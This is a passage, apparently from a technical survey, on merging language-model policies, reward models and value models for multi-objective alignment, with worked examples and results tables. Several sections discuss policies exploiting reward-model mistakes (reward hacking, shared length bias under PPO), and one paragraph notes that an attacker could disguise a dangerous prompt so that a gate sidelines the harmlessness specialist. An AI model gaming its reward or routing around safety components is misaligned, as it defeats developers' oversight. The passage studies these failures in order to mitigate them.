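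Tossing a coin for each prompt to choose which specialist answers would also average exactly 2 and 1, so linear mode connectivity guarantees only that merging is no worse on average than choosing a specialist at random. Rame and colleagues need a second, stronger assumption, that the merged models are Pareto-optimal, and they tested it by comparing those models with directly trained policies.

Research on other networks usually measures connectivity by the loss barrier. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, define this barrier as the highest loss on the line between two models minus the average loss of the two endpoints. A barrier near zero means the models are connected.

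Models trained from different random starting points usually have a high barrier between them, partly because many different sets of parameters can produce the same function. Shi and colleagues give an example from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. An attention score is the product of a "query" and a "key", which the network computes with two separate matrices. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves every score unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero. All attention scores are then equal, and the merged model can no longer pick out the relevant tokens, even though the two original models behave identically.

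The order of neurons creates the same problem, since shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the output. Kiss and colleagues trained image classifiers from different starting points and reordered the neurons of one to match the other. In networks 16 times the standard width, moving the weights a tenth of the way towards the matched model raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while the same step without matching lowered it by 0.07. In the narrowest networks, the barrier between the models stayed high even after matching.

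Specialists with a common starting point mostly avoid this, because fine-tuning makes small changes and is unlikely to flip signs or swap neurons. Longer training could in principle move them too far apart to merge, but merging still worked well when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and image captions.

### When merging equals combining logits

There is one case in which merging and logit combination are exactly the same. The last step of a language model multiplies its internal state h by a matrix W to get the logits. If the specialists differ only in this matrix, they all compute the same h, and

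λ₁·(W₁h) + … + λ_k·(W_k h) = (λ₁·W₁ + … + λ_k·W_k)·h.

The left side is the weighted sum of the specialists' logits, and the right side is what the merged model computes. Shi and colleagues point out that merging then gives the same result as Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD) under the usual KL penalty. The justification for MOD also applies to merging, which requires running only one model.

The equality no longer holds once earlier layers differ. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by u and then by v, starting from u = v = 2. One specialist has moved to (3, 2) and the other to (2, 3), so each multiplies its input by 6, and averaging their outputs gives the same result. The merged network, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies by 6.25, an error of about 4%. If the specialists had moved to (6, 2) and (2, 6), each would multiply by 12 and the merged network by 16, an error of 33%.

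The same thing happens in large networks. For small changes, the logits are almost linear in the parameters, so merging approximates a weighted sum of logits. The error comes from interactions between the specialists' changes and grows roughly with the square of the distance they have moved. This helps explain why a shared starting point matters and why opposed rewards, which pull the specialists further apart, make merging less accurate. Rame and colleagues observed this approximation in image captioning, where averaging the models' predictions did better than averaging their weights but doubled the computation needed for generation.

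### What MOD's theorem rules out

Shi and colleagues prove that merging is not guaranteed to produce an optimal policy. Under the usual KL penalty and many others, there exist a finite set of responses, a network whose output depends continuously on its parameters, a reference model, a set of rewards and a preference vector for which no weighted average of the optimal specialists' parameters is optimal for the weighted reward. This holds for any non-negative coefficients that sum to one, so choosing better coefficients wouldn't help.

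Suppose a network has a single parameter, and the network is the helpfulness specialist when that parameter is 0, the harmlessness specialist at 1, and the ideal compromise at 2. Merging the two specialists can only reach values between 0 and 1. The network's behaviour must change gradually over that range, but it can pass through quite different policies without reaching the compromise.

This requires at least three possible responses. With only two, a policy is determined by the probability it gives the first response. The ideal compromise gives that response a probability between the two specialists' probabilities, so any continuous path from one specialist to the other must pass through that compromise.

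The theorem refutes the claim that merging always contains the optimum. It doesn't show that merging usually fails, because the proof allows any continuous network, however unlike a fine-tuned language model. It also doesn't quantify how much reward the best merged model loses. Shi and colleagues themselves describe the earlier results with merging as competitive. They also warn that even when some merged model is optimal, the coefficients that produce it may be quite different from the user's weights on the objectives.

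### Why the user's weights may be the wrong coefficients

The reason is that some rewards are more sensitive than others to a change in the parameters. Rame and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its specialist,

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i·‖θ − θ_i‖²,

where η_i sets how steeply it falls. They show that the best model for the weighted reward is then a merged model, with coefficients proportional to w_i·η_i. If the user weights two objectives equally but the second reward falls four times as steeply, the best coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8.

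The size of this effect varies. When Rame and colleagues merged captioning models, using the user's weights directly was close to optimal, but Kong and colleagues found that doing so on a summarisation task left up to 24.7% of the attainable utility unused. Developers should therefore check the coefficients on held-out prompts.

In the simple case, each reward falls equally steeply in every direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example where this isn't so. A model has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

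r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), where their respective rewards, r₁ and r₂, reach their maximum of 0. Merging them with equal weights gives (2, 0), where r₁ is −2 and r₂ is −5, for an average of −3.5. The highest possible average is −2.6, at (2, −0.6). The best y is closer to the second specialist's value because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁ is, while the best x is halfway between the specialists because both rewards are equally sensitive to x.

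Better coefficients can recover about 70% of the original shortfall of 0.9. The best point on the line between the specialists is about (2.43, −0.43), which puts 0.71 of the weight on the second specialist and scores −2.86. The rest of the shortfall is unavoidable with these two specialists, because the optimum isn't on the line between them.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues instead change the models being merged, training one on 0.6·r₁ + 0.4·r₂ and the other on 0.4·r₁ + 0.6·r₂. The optima of these mixed rewards are (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their average is almost exactly the true optimum.

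| What is merged | Coefficients | Result | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two specialists | 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Two specialists | 0.29 and 0.71 | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Two models trained on mixed rewards | 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| True optimum | none | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

The example favours mixed rewards, because both models were trained for preferences close to the one requested. If the user instead cares only about r₁, the ordinary specialist is exactly right and scores 0. To reach that preference from the mixed-reward models, we must extrapolate beyond the first one, with coefficients of 3 and −2. The result is about (1, 0.06), which scores −0.87.

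### Bone Soup

The full method, Bone Soup, trains one "backbone" model per objective on a mixture of all the rewards. A matrix B lists the mixtures. For three objectives it is

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone 1 | b | (1 − b)/2 | (1 − b)/2 |
| Backbone 2 | (1 − b)/2 | b | (1 − b)/2 |
| Backbone 3 | (1 − b)/2 | (1 − b)/2 | b |

With b = 0.6, the first backbone is trained with a weight of 0.6 on its main objective and 0.2 on each of the others. With b = 1, every backbone is trained only on its main objective, and the method reduces to Rewarded Soups.

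To serve a user, Bone Soup finds the coefficients for which the backbones' mixtures add up to the preference vector, λ = B⁻¹w. For two objectives, this gives

λ₁ = (w₁ + b − 1)/(2b − 1), λ₂ = 1 − λ₁.

If b = 0.8, a user who wants (0.8, 0.2) gets the first backbone unchanged. For a user who wants (1, 0), the coefficients are 1.33 and −0.33, so the merged model lies outside the line segment between the backbones.

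Xie, Zhang and colleagues choose b by training backbones with b set to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and comparing their hypervolumes. This search increases training compute by as much as 60%. They also move each merged model further from the starting model, by a factor chosen on validation data.

A theorem in a later paper, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, identifies preferences for which Bone Soup does better than Rewarded Soups. It assumes two rewards that fall with the squared distance from their optima, equally in all directions but at different rates. Bone Soup then earns a higher weighted reward whenever the user's weight on the first objective lies between

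(1 − √(2b² − 2b + 1))/2 and (1 + √(2b² − 2b + 1))/2.

For b = 0.6, the range is 0.14 to 0.86, and for any b it covers at least 71% of possible preferences. Near the extremes, Rewarded Soups can perform better, as in the example above.

However, the theorem compares Bone Soup only with specialists merged using the user's weights as the merging coefficients. It makes the same assumptions as Rame and colleagues' simple case, in which some merge of the specialists is exactly optimal, so Rewarded Soups with the right coefficients would do at least as well as Bone Soup. The theorem also doesn't cover the two-parameter example, where r₂ falls more steeply in one direction than in the other.

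The experimental evidence is stronger. With seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, Bone Soup improved both the hypervolume and the mean inner product (MIP) for all three pairs of objectives.

| Objectives | Rewarded Soups, hypervolume | Bone Soup, hypervolume | Rewarded Soups, MIP | Bone Soup, MIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 2.11 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 2.06 |
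| Two measures of summary quality | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.89 |

Xie, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a change in the preference vector moved every reward in the requested direction. For helpfulness and harmlessness, this held for 84% of pairs of preference vectors with Rewarded Soups and 100% with Bone Soup.

On a question-answering task with T5-large, a smaller and older model, hypervolume rose modestly, from 0.28 to 0.35 for factuality and relevance, from 0.82 to 0.86 for completeness and relevance, and from 0.17 to 0.20 for factuality and completeness. Control was slightly worse for the last two pairs.

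Part of the improvement seems to come from better training. When the policy was trained on factuality alone, it quickly moved away from the reference model, and training had to stop early. With mixed rewards, training was more stable and the model ended up more factual, even though factuality had less weight. In the two-parameter example, a specialist is always the best model for its own reward. Real training can fall well short of that optimum, and when it does, a second reward may improve results even on the first objective.

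Mixing the objectives matters more than the exact mixture. Xie, Zhang and colleagues compared twelve set-ups on the question-answering task, eight of them with randomly chosen matrices, and Rewarded Soups came last for every pair of objectives. The matrices all gave one objective 0.6 to 0.8 of the weight, so the comparison doesn't cover very different mixtures.

The merging coefficients matter more. Merging the backbones at the user's weights, without the correction from B⁻¹, did worse than Rewarded Soups on the factuality and completeness pair and only slightly better on the other two pairs. This makes sense because, with b = 0.6, a user who asks for factuality alone would get a model trained with 40% of the weight on something else.

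The extra push away from the starting model may also explain some of the gain, since Xie, Zhang and colleagues describe it only for Bone Soup. They used no human judges, but GPT-4 preferred Bone Soup to Rewarded Soups across preferences for factuality and relevance, which is some evidence that the gains extend beyond the reward models used in training.

Negative coefficients are safe only within limits. Bone Soup's backbones are close together, so a model merged with coefficients of even 3 and −2 can stay near them. When Shi and colleagues merged ordinary specialists with coefficients of 5 and −4, the model repeated the word "Start". MOD still produced fluent text with the same coefficients.

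### When changes to the same parameter conflict

Two specialists may change the same parameter in opposite directions. If helpfulness training raises it by 0.4 and harmlessness training lowers it by 0.3, an equal merge raises it by only 0.05, and both changes are nearly lost. An equal merge also halves any change that only one specialist made, even though nothing conflicts with it.

Researchers who merge models for different tasks, such as translation and coding, have developed remedies. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) first discards each model's smallest changes. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose three models change a parameter by +0.4, −0.3 and +0.02. A plain average gives +0.04. TIES drops the 0.02 as too small, chooses the positive direction because 0.4 is larger than 0.3,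 and keeps the full +0.4.

DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2024), randomly discards some of the changes that fine-tuning made to each model's parameters and scales up the rest. If it drops 90% of a model's changes, it multiplies the others by 10, so the expected change to each parameter stays the same. Few parameters then have changes from more than one model, so fewer changes conflict. Developers can then average the models or merge them with TIES.

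These methods suit tasks that interfere by accident, where one model can be good at all of them. Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict by nature, and opposite changes to a parameter may then reflect the trade-off the user wants to control. TIES drops the smaller side, which settles the trade-off for that parameter regardless of the user's preference. Xie, Zhang and colleagues also argue that such methods are meant to produce a single model with many skills and weren't designed for adjustable preferences. Merging can still be useful for building a model for one fixed preference vector, as the next method does.

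### Merging differently for each prompt

When the coefficients are fixed, the same ones are used for every prompt. But in the simple case above, the best coefficients depend on how steeply each reward falls, which can differ between prompts. A small move away from the harmlessness specialist may sharply lower the harmlessness score for a dangerous request but make no difference for an algebra question.

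Coefficients that vary with the input needn't require building a new model each time. An adapter adds a small matrix D_i to a frozen matrix W. For an input h,

W·h + λ₁·(D₁h) + … + λ_k·(D_k h) = (W + λ₁·D₁ + … + λ_k·D_k)·h.

The model can therefore compute each adapter's contribution separately and weight it during the forward pass, which has the same effect within that layer as merging the matrices. This requires keeping all the adapters in memory and running them.

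*Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a system called HoE. HoE subtracts the starting model's parameters from those of each existing specialist and compresses the difference into an adapter. It also merges specialists to make adapters for intermediate preferences, such as equal weight on two objectives. At each layer, small networks called routers use the internal state to set how much of each adapter to apply.

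HoE trains each router for one preference vector, using reinforcement learning with the adapters frozen. It uses a form of Tchebycheff scalarisation, which focuses on the worst-performing objective. When a user supplies a preference vector, HoE picks the adapters and routers with the nearest vectors and blends them in proportions that reproduce the requested vector.

Li and colleagues report that HoE produces better Pareto fronts than Rewarded Soups, MOD and the other methods they compared on assistant, summarisation and safety tasks covering ten objectives. The whole study tested 200 preference vectors against 15 baselines. They describe HoE as eliminating model training, but this is true only of the specialists and adapters, since the routers still need reinforcement learning and reward models. Rewarded Soups needs neither once the specialists exist, so some of HoE's advantage may come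 from this extra training.

Evolutionary Soups, the method of Kong and colleagues, finds its gating networks with an evolutionary search. It starts with a population of random gates, combines and randomly alters their parameters, and tests them on fresh prompts. Each round, it discards the gates that others dominate and builds the next population one gate at a time, adding the one that most increases the hypervolume. Because the search keeps the rewards separate, it can retain trade-offs in a non-convex part of the Pareto front that no weighted sum would select.

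After the search, the system selects the gate in the final population that scored best for the user's preference vector, which isn't an input to any gate. Selecting a gate this way avoids assuming that merging coefficients should equal preference weights, but the user can only get trade-offs that the search has found.

Evolutionary Soups had the best hypervolume and weighted reward among the adjustable methods tested on three tasks, covering safety, summarisation and a general assistant. It also had the best Tchebycheff score, and Kong and colleagues reported an improvement of about 20%.

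Varying the coefficients by layer and prompt can't shrink the set of reachable results, because a gate could always output the same coefficients everywhere. The difficulty is learning gates that also work on new prompts. Kong and colleagues' guarantees cover only prompts like those used in the search, not adversarial ones. An attacker may be able to write a dangerous request that the gate treats as ordinary, and the harmlessness specialist would then have little influence on the answer. Fixed coefficients don't have this weakness because they don't depend on the prompt.

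## Can reward models themselves be merged?

Developers can average the weights of reward models just as they average those of policies. Merging reward models trained for the same objective should make the scores more reliable, because any disagreement between these models is error. Developers also merge reward models for different objectives, which should give one model that scores a trade-off. Much of the disagreement between these models is genuine, since a blunt answer may deserve a high score for helpfulness and a low one for politeness.

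### Averaging the scores

The older way to make a reward more reliable is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several separately trained reward models. If one of them overrates a certain kind of response, the policy gains less from exploiting that mistake.

How much this helps depends on how many mistakes the models have in common. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, and half of that variance comes from mistakes that all the models make. The error of an average over M models then has a variance of

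0.5 + 0.5/M.

Six models reduce it to 0.58, but no number of models can bring it below 0.5. This fits the conclusion of *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking (another name for over-optimisation) but don't eliminate it.

Ensembles also take more compute, since M reward models have to score every response during training. In *WARM* (weight averaged reward models), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) try to get the same benefit from a single network. They train M reward models on the same comparisons, all derived from the same pretrained model. The runs see the data in different orders and have slightly different learning rates and dropout settings, and some start from different checkpoints of the earlier fine-tuning. They then take the equal average of the models' final weights to get a single reward model.

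### Why averaging weights is close to averaging scores

Let φ̄ be the averaged weights and write each model's weights as φ_i = φ̄ + δ_i. If the models are close together, the score of each one is approximately

r(φ_i) ≈ r(φ̄) + g·δ_i,

where g is the gradient of the score at φ̄, which says how the score responds to a small change in each weight. Now average over the models. The δ_i are deviations from a mean, so they sum to zero, and the average score is approximately r(φ̄), the score of the merged model. This is the same approximation that connects merged policies to combined logits, and it too gets worse as the models move apart.

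Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues checked it on summaries of Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons between summaries unlike those in the training data. For pairs of reward models, averaging the weights and averaging the scores gave almost the same accuracy, and both beat the individual models. But the gains were small, as all the accuracies they plot are around 76% and differ by less than one percentage point. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run worked less well, probably because the checkpoints were too similar and the earlier one was less accurate.

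### Noisy labels

The two kinds of average give different results when the training labels are unreliable, which they often are. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, agreed with each other in only 72.6% of cases.

To study this, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels. The merged model reproduced far fewer of the wrong labels than the score ensemble did. It was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training examples, about as good or better on new examples of the same kind, and better on summaries from other models. In the pair of reward models they plot, its advantage on those summaries was again less than a percentage point.

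They explain the difference with a simplified two-layer network. Suppose a training run learns to use some feature of the text with probability p. In a large ensemble, a fraction p of the models use the feature, so it has a weight of p in the average score. Merging averages each layer separately, so the layer that detects the feature and the layer that turns it into a score each end up at p times their full strength. The feature's weight in the merged model is therefore p × p, or p².

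| Share of runs that learn the feature | Weight in averaged scores | Weight in merged model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Features that help a model memorise particular mislabelled examples tend to differ from run to run, so merging nearly removes them. In a network with L layers the weight would be p^L, which makes the effect stronger. This relies on the strong assumptions that features never overlap and that a network either uses a feature fully or ignores it, so the table shows only the direction of the effect and doesn't predict its size.

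### Training a policy against WARM

Small gains in a reward model's accuracy can still matter once a policy learns to exploit its mistakes. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning and scored their summaries with a larger "control" reward model. With a single reward model, the control score rose and then collapsed. With WARM, it rose higher and collapsed later, and both effects were larger with six models than with two. Ten models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, and the researchers suspect the four added models were too inaccurate to help. The best KL penalty was also weaker for WARM than for a single reward model, since the policy could safely move further from its starting point.

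In the best-known result, a policy trained with a six-model WARM had a 79.4% win rate against a policy trained with the best single reward model. The large PaLM model that judged the comparison had also labeled the reward models' training data. The result therefore shows that the policy trained with WARM matched PaLM's preferences more closely, but not whether people would prefer its summaries.

There is less evidence comparing WARM with ensembles than with single models. The experiments only included ensembles of two models, to limit computing costs. A two-model WARM did clearly better than a two-model ensemble in reinforcement learning, but the experiments don't show whether merging six models works better than averaging their scores.

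### Mistakes that every model makes

If every reward model favours long summaries, WARM will probably favour them too, as Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge. Their theory suggests that merging could even make the problem worse. In the table above, a preference for length that every run learns keeps its full weight of 1, while a real sign of quality that only half the runs learn falls from 0.5 in a score ensemble to 0.25 in WARM. Length then counts four times as much as quality instead of twice as much.

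*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests WARM on this kind of problem, together with InfoRM and RRM, two other designs meant to resist reward hacking. All three gave higher rewards to biased responses than to unbiased ones. During PPO training of the policies, the share of biased responses rose with all three, but much faster with WARM than with the other two.

Another result in *Alignment Tampering* is evidence against the p² effect as the explanation. When the researchers instead sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, bias rose almost identically for all three reward models as the number of samples grew. This suggests that WARM's scores aren't much more biased than the other models' scores. With a smoother reward, PPO may simply learn all rewarded behaviour faster, including the bias. I know of no experiment that separates these explanations, so I conclude only that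 merging doesn't remove a bias that all the models share.

Merging also hides disagreement between reward models. If three models score one response 4, 4 and 4 and another 8, 4 and 0, both responses average 4, and a merged model would give both roughly that score. An ensemble keeps the separate scores, so a developer can see that the second average is unreliable and penalise it.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) shows that such signals are useful. Its reward model, URM, predicts a mean and a variance for each HelpSteer2 attribute. The largest gap between the scores of an ensemble of three URMs gives a second measure of uncertainty. This gap was much larger for numerical calculations, chosen as an unfamiliar kind of input, and discarding uncertain scores left a more accurate set. In PPO, a policy trained on URM's scores alone had a win rate of 60.2% against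 its starting model, and penalising very uncertain responses raised the win rate further.

The PPO experiment used the variance that a single URM predicts, so one network can supply some of this information without an ensemble. But neither kind of uncertainty reveals a mistake that all the models make confidently.

### Merging experts inside one reward model

WARM still requires M training runs. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) gets several sets of weights to merge from a single run. It starts from a fine-tuned language model and makes eight copies, or "experts", of its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. One expert handles every token with a fixed weight of 0.75. For each token, a router picks two, four or six of the other seven, and these share the remaining 0.25.

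After training this larger model on comparisons, Fu and Xue merge the experts in each layer back into one:

Θ = 0.75·Θ_shared + g₁·Θ₁ + … + g₇·Θ₇, with g₁ + … + g₇ = 0.25.

They fit the g's on 1,000 of the training comparisons and freeze everything else. The result is an ordinary reward model that takes no more compute to run than one trained in the usual way.

With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PPO against an ordinary reward model made the score from a larger "gold" reward model rise early and then collapse, which is a familiar pattern. With UMM-RM, the gold score peaked higher and fell less. When the router picked four or six experts, the gold score was generally higher than with a three-model WARM or an ensemble of four reward models. Fu and Xue tried three versions of the ensemble, using the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

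These baselines were weak, though. On human comparisons for helpfulness, the ordinary reward model picked the preferred response in 44.6% of cases, which is worse than chance. The average-score ensemble reached 55.0% and the best UMM-RM 57.6%. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate, so it may share their biases.

It is also unclear whether the protection against over-optimisation here comes from merging. Fu and Xue also ran PPO against the unmerged experts. With six experts per token, the merged model's gold score peaked higher but then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising. Perhaps training with several experts provides most of the protection, and merging mainly reduces the compute needed to run the result. The shared expert's weight matters too. At 0.1, over-optimisation returned, and at 0.9 the final gold score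 was the lowest of the four settings tried.

### Giving a reward model a new skill

A reward model trained on general preferences may be unable to distinguish a correct proof from one that only looks correct, and comparisons labelled by mathematicians are expensive. Language models fine-tuned on mathematics, however, are free to download. *DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) merges one of these into a reward model, although the language model was never trained to score responses.

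Both models must descend from the same pretrained model. The merged transformer layers are

θ = λ·θ_language model + (1 − λ)·θ_reward model.

Lin, Li and colleagues keep the reward model's final layer unchanged. They average the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) for tokens that both models have, and copy the embedding when only one model has the token.

They merged a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model with two mathematics models, MetaMath and MAmmoTH, and with a coding model of their own, setting λ to 0.35. The last column of the table shows how often a chatbot's answer to a school mathematics problem was correct when the reward model picked it from 16 attempts.

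| Reward model | RewardBench, mathematics | RewardBench, code | RewardBench, Chat Hard | Best of 16 (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 40.5 |
| Merged with coding model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | not tested |

The gains in mathematics are large for a method that needs no training. In a second test, with a Mistral reward model, the RewardBench mathematics score rose from 55.0 to 85.0. Merging the Llama reward model with both MAmmoTH and the coding model, at weights of 0.2 each, kept the mathematics score at 85.2 and gave a code score of 83.0.

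Lin, Li and colleagues say that each model helps most in its own domain. That holds for mathematics, but on RewardBench's coding problems MetaMath helped more than the coding model did, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning in general. They also report no significant loss elsewhere, although Chat Hard fell by two to three points with every merge, from a score that was already below chance.

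Choosing λ takes a small set of comparisons in the new domain. Fine-tuning the reward model directly on those comparisons was no better than merging. With one such set in mathematics, fine-tuning raised the model's RewardBench mathematics score only from 68.2 to 68.7. Merging worked best with λ between 0.2 and 0.5, and larger values damaged the reward model.

Merging didn't improve the reward model's ability to pick the best of 16 coding answers. The picked answers solved 17.2% of problems both before and after merging, perhaps because the chatbot seldom produced a correct program. Lin, Li and colleagues didn't train a policy against their merged models. Training is much more likely to exploit a reward model's weaknesses than choosing among 16 responses is, so it's unclear whether the improvement would hold.

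### Value models for different objectives

The coefficients for merging helpfulness and harmlessness reward models should follow the user's preference vector, unlike λ in DogeRM, which is unrelated to what a user wants. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues suggested averaging reward models with unequal coefficients for this purpose but didn't try it.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues come closest in *Merge and Guide*, with a system called MAGE. It merges value models, which predict the final reward of a response while the response is still incomplete, and uses the merged model to guide generation. For each objective, the value model V returns one prediction for every possible next token. Training minimises

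½·Σ_t (V(x, y_<t)[y_t] − r(x,y))²,

where the square brackets pick out the prediction for the token that actually came next. If a response earned a reward of 2, training moves the prediction at every one of its tokens towards 2. Over many responses, the prediction for a token approaches the average reward of the responses that continue with it. Unlike the token scores of an autoregressive reward model, these predictions aren't meant to be added up, since each is a forecast for the whole response.

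Xie, Zhang and colleagues call these explicit value models. Their implicit value models need no extra training and instead use the log-probability ratio between a policy tuned for an objective and the model it was tuned from, as proxy tuning does.

At each step, MAGE picks the token with the highest value of

π_base(y_t)·exp(γ·V(y_t)),

where γ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the base policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the value model predicts rewards of 1 and 2. With γ = 1, the products are 1.36 and 2.22, so the second token wins. With γ = 0.2 they are 0.61 and 0.45, and the first token wins.

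A guide can only choose among tokens that are likely under the base policy. Xie, Zhang and colleagues guided three fixed policies towards faithful and high-quality summaries, and each policy's results stayed similar however strong the guidance was. MAGE therefore uses Bone Soup, their method of merging policies trained on mixed rewards, to build a new base policy for each preference vector, and then applies the guide to it.

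### Merged guides compared with summed predictions

Instead of merging the value models, one can run them all and add up their predictions using the user's weights. If the predictions are accurate, this sum is exactly right, because the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expected values. Merging only approximates this sum. When a merged guide does better than the sum, merging must have reduced errors in the value models or in the way generation uses them.

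Xie, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether merged value models satisfy linear mode connectivity. They guided a policy with merged models and compared the rewards with a straight line between the results for the two original models. The rewards were above the line for helpfulness paired with harmlessness or humour, but a few points fell slightly below it for faithfulness paired with summary quality.

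The next table gives the hypervolumes of the full system, with seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. (They are on a different scale from the earlier results for Bone Soup.)

| Objectives | No guide (Bone Soup) | Implicit, summed | Implicit, merged | Explicit, summed | Explicit, merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 6.873 | 7.118 | 7.168 | 7.175 | 7.036 |
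| Helpfulness and humour | 9.457 | 9.647 | 9.654 | 10.952 | 10.088 |
| Faithfulness and summary quality | 2.563 | 2.636 | 2.724 | 2.582 | 2.501 |

For helpfulness and harmlessness, merging and summing give nearly the same Pareto front, whether the value models are implicit or explicit. For helpfulness and humour, the two fronts are close with implicit value models, but summing is clearly better with explicit ones. On summaries, the front from merging implicit value models dominates the one from summing.

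In experiments by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, merging explicit value models reduced the hypervolume by 1.9% for helpfulness and harmlessness, which is the loss they quote, and by 7.9% for helpfulness and humour. On summaries, guiding the model with the merged explicit value model gave worse results than using no guide. This may be partly because the value model for faithfulness was the hardest to train and its accuracy fluctuated more than the others'.

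The implicit guides have a small advantage in this table because Xie, Zhang and colleagues merged them with Bone Soup. When they used a plain weighted average instead, the hypervolumes were 7.022, 9.614 and 2.676, which is slightly worse than the sum for the first two pairs of objectives and still better for the third.

Explicit value models have their largest advantage on humour. The policy tuned for humour was unstable and repeatedly had to stop training early. An implicit value model inherits such problems from the policy, whereas an explicit one is trained by ordinary regression.

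Merging may also make the system easier to control. Xie, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a change in the preference vector moved every reward in the requested direction, and merged guides did at least as well as summed ones in every case. They suggest that separate models give conflicting signals, while a merged model balances the objectives internally. But the largest difference in the full system was 98.2% against 94.5%, which is two of the 55 pairs formed by the eleven preference vectors.

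### MAGE against other methods

The version of MAGE with merged implicit value models had a higher hypervolume than every competing method on all three pairs of objectives. The last row of this table shows the best version of MAGE for each pair.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Helpfulness and humour | Faithfulness and summary quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policies trained separately for each vector | 5.841 | 8.386 | 2.032 |
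| Rewards-in-Context | 1.989 | 3.519 | 2.647 |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | 6.220 | 8.224 | 2.020 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.053 | 8.538 | 2.048 |
| Bone Soup | 6.873 | 9.457 | 2.563 |
| MAGE, best version | 7.175 | 10.952 | 2.724 |

For helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soup alone achieved about two thirds of MAGE's lead over Multi-Objective Decoding, so better merging of the policy contributed more than the guide. For helpfulness and humour, the guide contributed more. On summaries, the closest competitor was Rewards-in-Context, which writes the desired rewards into the prompt. It followed changes in the preference vector correctly in 83.6% of pairs, compared with 98.2% for MAGE's best version.

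Separately trained policies did worse than Rewarded Soups here, although they should have been the benchmark. They contributed at most six points to each front, while other methods contributed up to eleven, and fewer points usually mean a smaller hypervolume. MAGE outperforming them is therefore not evidence that it is close to the best possible front.

The reward models that score these results were also used in training, and those for helpfulness and harmlessness agree with human choices only about 73% of the time. When GPT-4 instead compared responses with those of the starting model, MAGE with merged explicit value models again had a better front than Rewarded Soups for both harmlessness and humour, although the win rates didn't always change smoothly with the preference vector.

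Merging the guides also saves computation. With k objectives, a merged explicit guide requires two networks during generation, the policy and the guide, while summing separate guides requires k + 1. Training each explicit value model took about 22 GPU hours. Implicit guides avoid that training but also need the starting model, so they require three networks after merging. Xie, Zhang and colleagues count 2k + 1 for the summed version because they run the starting model once per objective. Running it once for all objectives would reduce this to k + 2, so the fair comparison for two objectives is three networks against four.

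A more thorough search can improve the results further. On summaries, keeping four partial responses during the search instead of one raised the hypervolume of the plainly averaged guide from 2.676 to 2.933. But generation took nearly twice as long, and one more of the 55 pairs of preference vectors came out in the wrong order.

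## How can one reward model follow changing user weights?

GenARM has to run one autoregressive reward model per objective at every token, and because these models learn separately, they may conflict when GenARM adds their scores. Lin and colleagues designed PARM to remove both problems with a single reward model that takes the preference vector as an input. During generation, the probability of the next token is proportional to

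π_base(y_t)·π_θ(α)(y_t)^(1/β),

where α is the preference vector (w in the earlier formulas) and θ(α) stands for the reward model's parameters, which change with it. The difficulty is making billions of parameters depend sensibly on two or three numbers.

### Low-rank adaptation

PARM builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. Let θ₀ be one of the network's matrices, with m rows and n columns. LoRA freezes θ₀ and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

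θ = θ₀ + s·B·A.

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The rank, r, is small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but with r = 8 LoRA learns only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. B usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

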